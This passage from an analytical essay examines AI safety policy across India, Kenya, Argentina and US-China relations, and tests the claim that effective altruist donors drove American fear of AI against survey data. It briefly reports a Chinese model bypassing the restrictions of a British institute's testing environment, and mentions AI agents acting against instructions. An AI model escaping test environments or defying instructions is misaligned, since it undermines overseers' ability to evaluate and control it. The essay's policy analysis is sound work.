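In February 2026 India hosted the summit that followed Paris. The summits' titles had gone from "safety" to "action", and India chose "impact". The organisers built the programme around people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Dozens of countries endorsed the closing declaration, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. AI companies made voluntary promises to share data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the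 White House science adviser, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The small size of India's safety community probably had less effect on the theme of the summit than on what material Indian officials had available when they planned it. A host that wants investment and speaks for poorer countries has its own reasons to prefer growth. France had made similar choices a year earlier, and so had an American government surrounded by effective altruists.

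### Kenya and Argentina

Africa and the Middle East have few effective altruists. The *EA Survey 2024* lists both, along with South East Asia, as regions with few or no respondents. Kenya is nevertheless a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and the only African one. It also has a safety group, the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu founded to train African researchers in AI safety and governance. The program's researchers have written about extreme risks from an African point of view.

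Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, is mainly about digital infrastructure, data and local innovation. Kenyan officials have access to other institutes' methods through the network, and the ten-language test included Swahili. But Kenya has no frontier AI company to examine and little money for testing, so its officials will mostly learn about loss of control from what other institutes choose to share.

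In Argentina, students and researchers started the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which runs courses and helps people begin research careers. Meanwhile, President Javier Milei's government has courted foreign AI companies by promising light regulation. The hub is a few years old at most, so it would be unfair to expect it to have changed national policy. Oxford's groups were at about the same stage a decade before any British minister took notice. The hub's best graduates may also leave for London or San Francisco, as happened in Australia.

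### What changes, and who fills the gap

Where these communities have few members, ministers take advice from people they already know. Ministers in China turn to eminent professors and the security ministry, those in Singapore to university security researchers, and those in Japan to officials and industry. These advisers are often better connected than any effective altruist. But most of them have not spent their careers on the problem of AI resisting its operators, and the institutes they run mostly test for the problems they already know.

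The communities' absence only partly explains why some governments do less about loss of control. Governments without a frontier developer also lack early access to unreleased models, which the British institute obtained through promises from three companies. Tests of autonomy and deception are expensive and need staff whom those companies pay very well. An Indian or Kenyan institute staffed by effective altruists would still face both problems. South Korea has few community members but included loss of control in its institute's remit, which suggests that money and access may now matter at least as much as belief.

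Dependence on British and American findings is easier to establish. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model made by Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a testing environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. China's national association had no programme that could have found this. Foreign findings cost a government little, and it can act on them quickly if it trusts them. But the institution producing them may stop publishing, as the American center did. A government may also doubt results from a rival country's laboratory, particularly when they concern its own companies.

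Countries with few specialists also have less influence on international assessments. Britain's institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and many of the writers work at British or American organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Governments can nominate members of the advisory panel, and three leading Chinese scientists helped to oversee the first edition, but commenting on a draft is a smaller role than writing it. A writer from Nairobi might have asked different questions, such as what happens to a country that relies on foreign AI systems it cannot switch off.

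One advantage of the substitutes is that nobody in Beijing can dismiss Andrew Yao's warnings by linking them to effective altruism, as officials in Washington can with warnings there. Suspicion in Beijing falls on Americans instead. When Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and state media compared it to a Cold War tactic. Chinese scientists were not free to make the same proposal, though it might have been better received from one of them.

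### Rival powers

Uneven concern could be dangerous for the United States and China. If one government fears losing control of AI and the other mainly fears falling behind, the first will hesitate to accept limits that the second may ignore. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks that cooperation will be necessary in the long run but that China's willingness "to make and abide by" strong commitments is low. An expert quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said China had used its talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats with no technical knowledge of AI.

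The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump was the less worried of the two presidents, although the United States has by far the most effective altruists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also describes a more ordinary obstacle, that neither government has yet built the machinery to hold a serious technical conversation about AI.

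Others are more hopeful, because China has arrived at similar language by a different route. Singer and colleagues call China's safety association an example of ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. MIRI collected Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026 to show that Beijing is willing to negotiate. MIRI wants an international agreement to restrain AI, so it had a reason to pick hopeful quotations. It also published them two months before Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal. Chinese and American actions also give the hopeful view some support. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the September 2026 summit the two governments promised a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow down.

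Governments don't need the same motives to agree on limits. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American arms control community in 1972, but it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its leaders thought the treaty served their interests. The Chinese Communist Party's fear of any power outside its command might make it take a disobedient AI system very seriously. That fear could also lead it to reject foreign inspection, and without some inspection neither side could tell whether the other was keeping a promise about the models in its data centres.

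An incident channel requires much less. Officials on both sides must be able to recognise a serious escape and be allowed to tell the other side about it. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that companies and researchers should have their own direct channels. The Chinese side has qualified people at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. If the foreign ministry sends them to the talks, that will be better evidence of concern than another statement about human control.

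## Opinion surveys: did the communities create the public's fear?

On 10 November 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused effective altruist donors of turning the American public against AI. In his post, reproduced in *Stanford Survey Reveals ‘Great Divide’ in Global AI Optimism*, he said that 83% of respondents in China saw AI products and services as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. "This is what those EA billionaires bought with their propaganda money," he wrote. He took the size of the spending from Weiss-Blatt's count of donations. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI poses unprecedented risks.

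Sacks was right that Americans are gloomy about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five high-quality surveys with different wordings, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. But the presence of a well-funded movement in the same country does not show that it caused those views.

### The survey behind the claim

Both of Sacks's figures appear in Stanford University's yearly review of AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, in a chapter by Capstick (2025). They came from the polling company Ipsos (2024), which interviewed 23,685 adults under 75 in 32 countries, mostly online, between 19 April and 3 May 2024. The sample included about 1,000 people in each of China and the United States. Ipsos asked respondents how far they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks".

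The question doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Somebody could disagree with the statement because of bad customer-service chatbots, or agree with it while fearing a catastrophe in thirty years. The 61% of Americans who didn't agree did not all see more harm than good, since 41% of Americans disagreed and about a fifth did not know. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population, while the American one was representative. Better sampling in China would probably narrow the 44-point gap but is unlikely to close it.

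The gap is also older than the communities' best-known public appeals, the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Ipsos published the first round of the survey in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. China was already at 78%, according to Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*, and the United States was at 35%. The American figure rose to 37% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These changes are small enough to be chance, but if donors' money was making Americans more pessimistic in those years, the figure should have fallen. A supporter of Sacks could answer that without that money it would have risen faster, as it did in France and Germany, which both gained 10 points between 2022 and 2024. But Britain gained 8 points, and its community is denser than the American one. In the 2026 round, China was at 85% and the United States at 38% (Malay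 Mail, 2026).

Expectations about the economy may explain more of the difference. Capstick notes that 72% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with fewer than 25% of Americans. People who expect a technology to make them richer have good reason to like it, although general optimism could also explain both answers.

### Worry in countries with few members

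If the communities created the public's fear, people should worry less in countries where the communities have few members. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) combines interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States, conducted in early 2025, and American data. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% in South Korea. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that only Italy matched the American level.

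Italy, Greece and Brazil are not among the movement's main countries, so a country's public can evidently become as worried about AI as the American public without a large community or a billionaire donor of its own.

Italy and Brazil are less clear counterexamples on the question Sacks used, because 53% of Italians and 56% of Brazilians told Ipsos that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. France and Belgium are better ones. Only 41% of French and 38% of Belgian respondents agreed, about the same as in the United States, and France's safety organisations were only about a year old. The next table compares Ipsos's 2024 results with the density of effective altruists in six countries where both figures exist.

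| Country | Effective altruists in the survey, per million people | See more benefits than drawbacks | Say AI products make them nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6.7 | 36% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 | 46% | 64% |
| Australia | 3.0 | 44% | 64% |
| Canada | 2.4 | 40% | 63% |
| United States | 2.1 | 39% | 64% |
| Germany | 1.7 | 47% | 44% |

The Dutch have the densest community of the six and the lowest opinion of AI's benefits, which fits Sacks's claim, but the relationship disappears among the other five. The Dutch figure was 43% a year earlier, in a survey of only about 500 people, so some of the drop since then may be chance.

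The pattern is clearer in the last column, where the six most nervous of the 32 countries were Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada, all mainly English-speaking. The communities write mostly in English, so this is probably the survey's best evidence that they had some influence on the public. But films or newspaper stories about job losses could produce the same pattern, since they also travel easily between English-speaking countries.

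Newer surveys suggest that attitudes to AI differ more between richer and poorer countries than between countries with many and few effective altruists. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported high levels of worry in Western countries, but *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) notes that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries polled. In June 2026 the research firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, and people there often linked AI to economic growth and new opportunities.

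### Who has heard of effective altruism

Hardly any Americans knew what effective altruism was when Sacks accused its donors of changing public opinion. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. It estimated that 12% would say they had heard of the movement, but people often claim to recognise things they don't know. For example, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented.

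The researchers therefore asked anyone who claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it. Between 1% and 2% of adults knew what it was by a lenient standard that accepted vague allusions to its ideas, and fewer than 1% did by a strict standard. Awareness has probably grown since the administration began attacking the movement in 2026.

Too few Americans know of effective altruism for the public to have got its fear directly from effective altruists, but the communities could still have influenced people indirectly. A voter could have read about the extinction statement in a newspaper, for example, without learning who had funded the organisation behind it. If much of the public's fear came from the communities in this way, we would expect people to worry mostly about the dangers the communities emphasise.

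### What people say they fear

Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended the movement to Roytburg, argued that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss" and not about the billionaires' concerns. He was right about jobs. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Only 5% expected more jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern was still rising. In an earlier Pew study, 61% of young adults thought AI could harm people's ability to think creatively.

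When the polling company YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in March 2026, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Long-standing campaigns on privacy and misinformation have little to do with effective altruism, and people can worry about losing their jobs to machines without philosophers prompting them.

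Adelstein still drew the contrast too sharply. In Public First's survey, loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Asked to choose in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of the American adults surveyed were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

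Far fewer than a third of the public could have read the communities' literature. Some people may have picked up its arguments second-hand, but films about machines turning on people had a much larger audience. Using AI may also make people more concerned. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users probably also read more about AI, so the difference could come from using the tools or from the reading.

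### How many people fear extinction

The most widely reported recent figure is from a September 2026 Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Other questions produced very different results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely.

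| Date (2026) | Reported by | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September | Forlini, on Politico's poll | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| September | Quinnipiac University Poll | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

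The same person could give all of these answers. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might call it a moderate risk and feel concerned, but would not call it likely. Surveys also tend to find high levels of concern when they name a frightening possibility and ask people how concerned they are about it. Even a commenter on the effective altruists' own forum, in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, thought the wording of an earlier YouGov question had probably biased its result.

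The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the Politico poll followed warnings from industry figures, and Quinnipiac's poll came after reports of AI agents acting against instructions. The Politico result was out by 16 September, when the administration had barely begun attacking effective altruism, so it is poor evidence for or against Forlini's suggestion that hostility to AI grew after those attacks began.

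Party politics has also changed who is afraid. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Liberals may have come to distrust a technology that a Republican president was promoting. A national campaign of persuasion could also have worked better on liberals, especially as most effective altruists lean left, but distrust is the simpler explanation.

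Few people who expect extinction treat it as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. If donors had set out to frighten voters, they would have had little success by the summer of 2026.

### The public and the officials

General nervousness about AI rose before most of the government action of 2023. Ipsos surveyed people that May and June, several months before the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), 52% of respondents across the countries surveyed said AI products made them nervous, up 13 points from the first round. Ipsos puts the rise at 12 points and found an increase in every country it had surveyed before. Most of those countries had few effective altruists, but ChatGPT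 had reached most of them at about the same time.

Public opinion could therefore have encouraged ministers to act on AI. It gave them much less reason to focus on loss of control, because voters worried more about other harms and rarely treated AI as a priority. The British government had also mentioned "non-aligned" AI in 2021, without public pressure.

Capstick describes a survey of about 1,000 American local policymakers, who worked far from Washington's think tanks. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 55.7% in 2022 to 73.7% in 2023. Their most popular policies were stricter data privacy rules (80.4%) and retraining for the unemployed (76.2%). The published results don't show how they would have ranked loss of control, but they do show that support for regulation could rise sharply after ChatGPT's release among officials who had no Horizon fellows working for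 them.

Sacks's evidence is about the public, and it doesn't support his claim. The communities could have influenced officials even if they failed to change public opinion. Changing the views of more than 250 million American adults takes years of mass publicity, while a reporting rule in an executive order may depend on a few dozen people. An opinion poll wouldn't measure the effect of an adviser's draft or a fellowship in a senator's office.

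By late 2026, voters had become a more plausible source of pressure on politicians. In an October poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. A politician who now promises to keep AI under human control may be following the polls, so new promises are weaker evidence of the communities' influence than the decisions of 2023.
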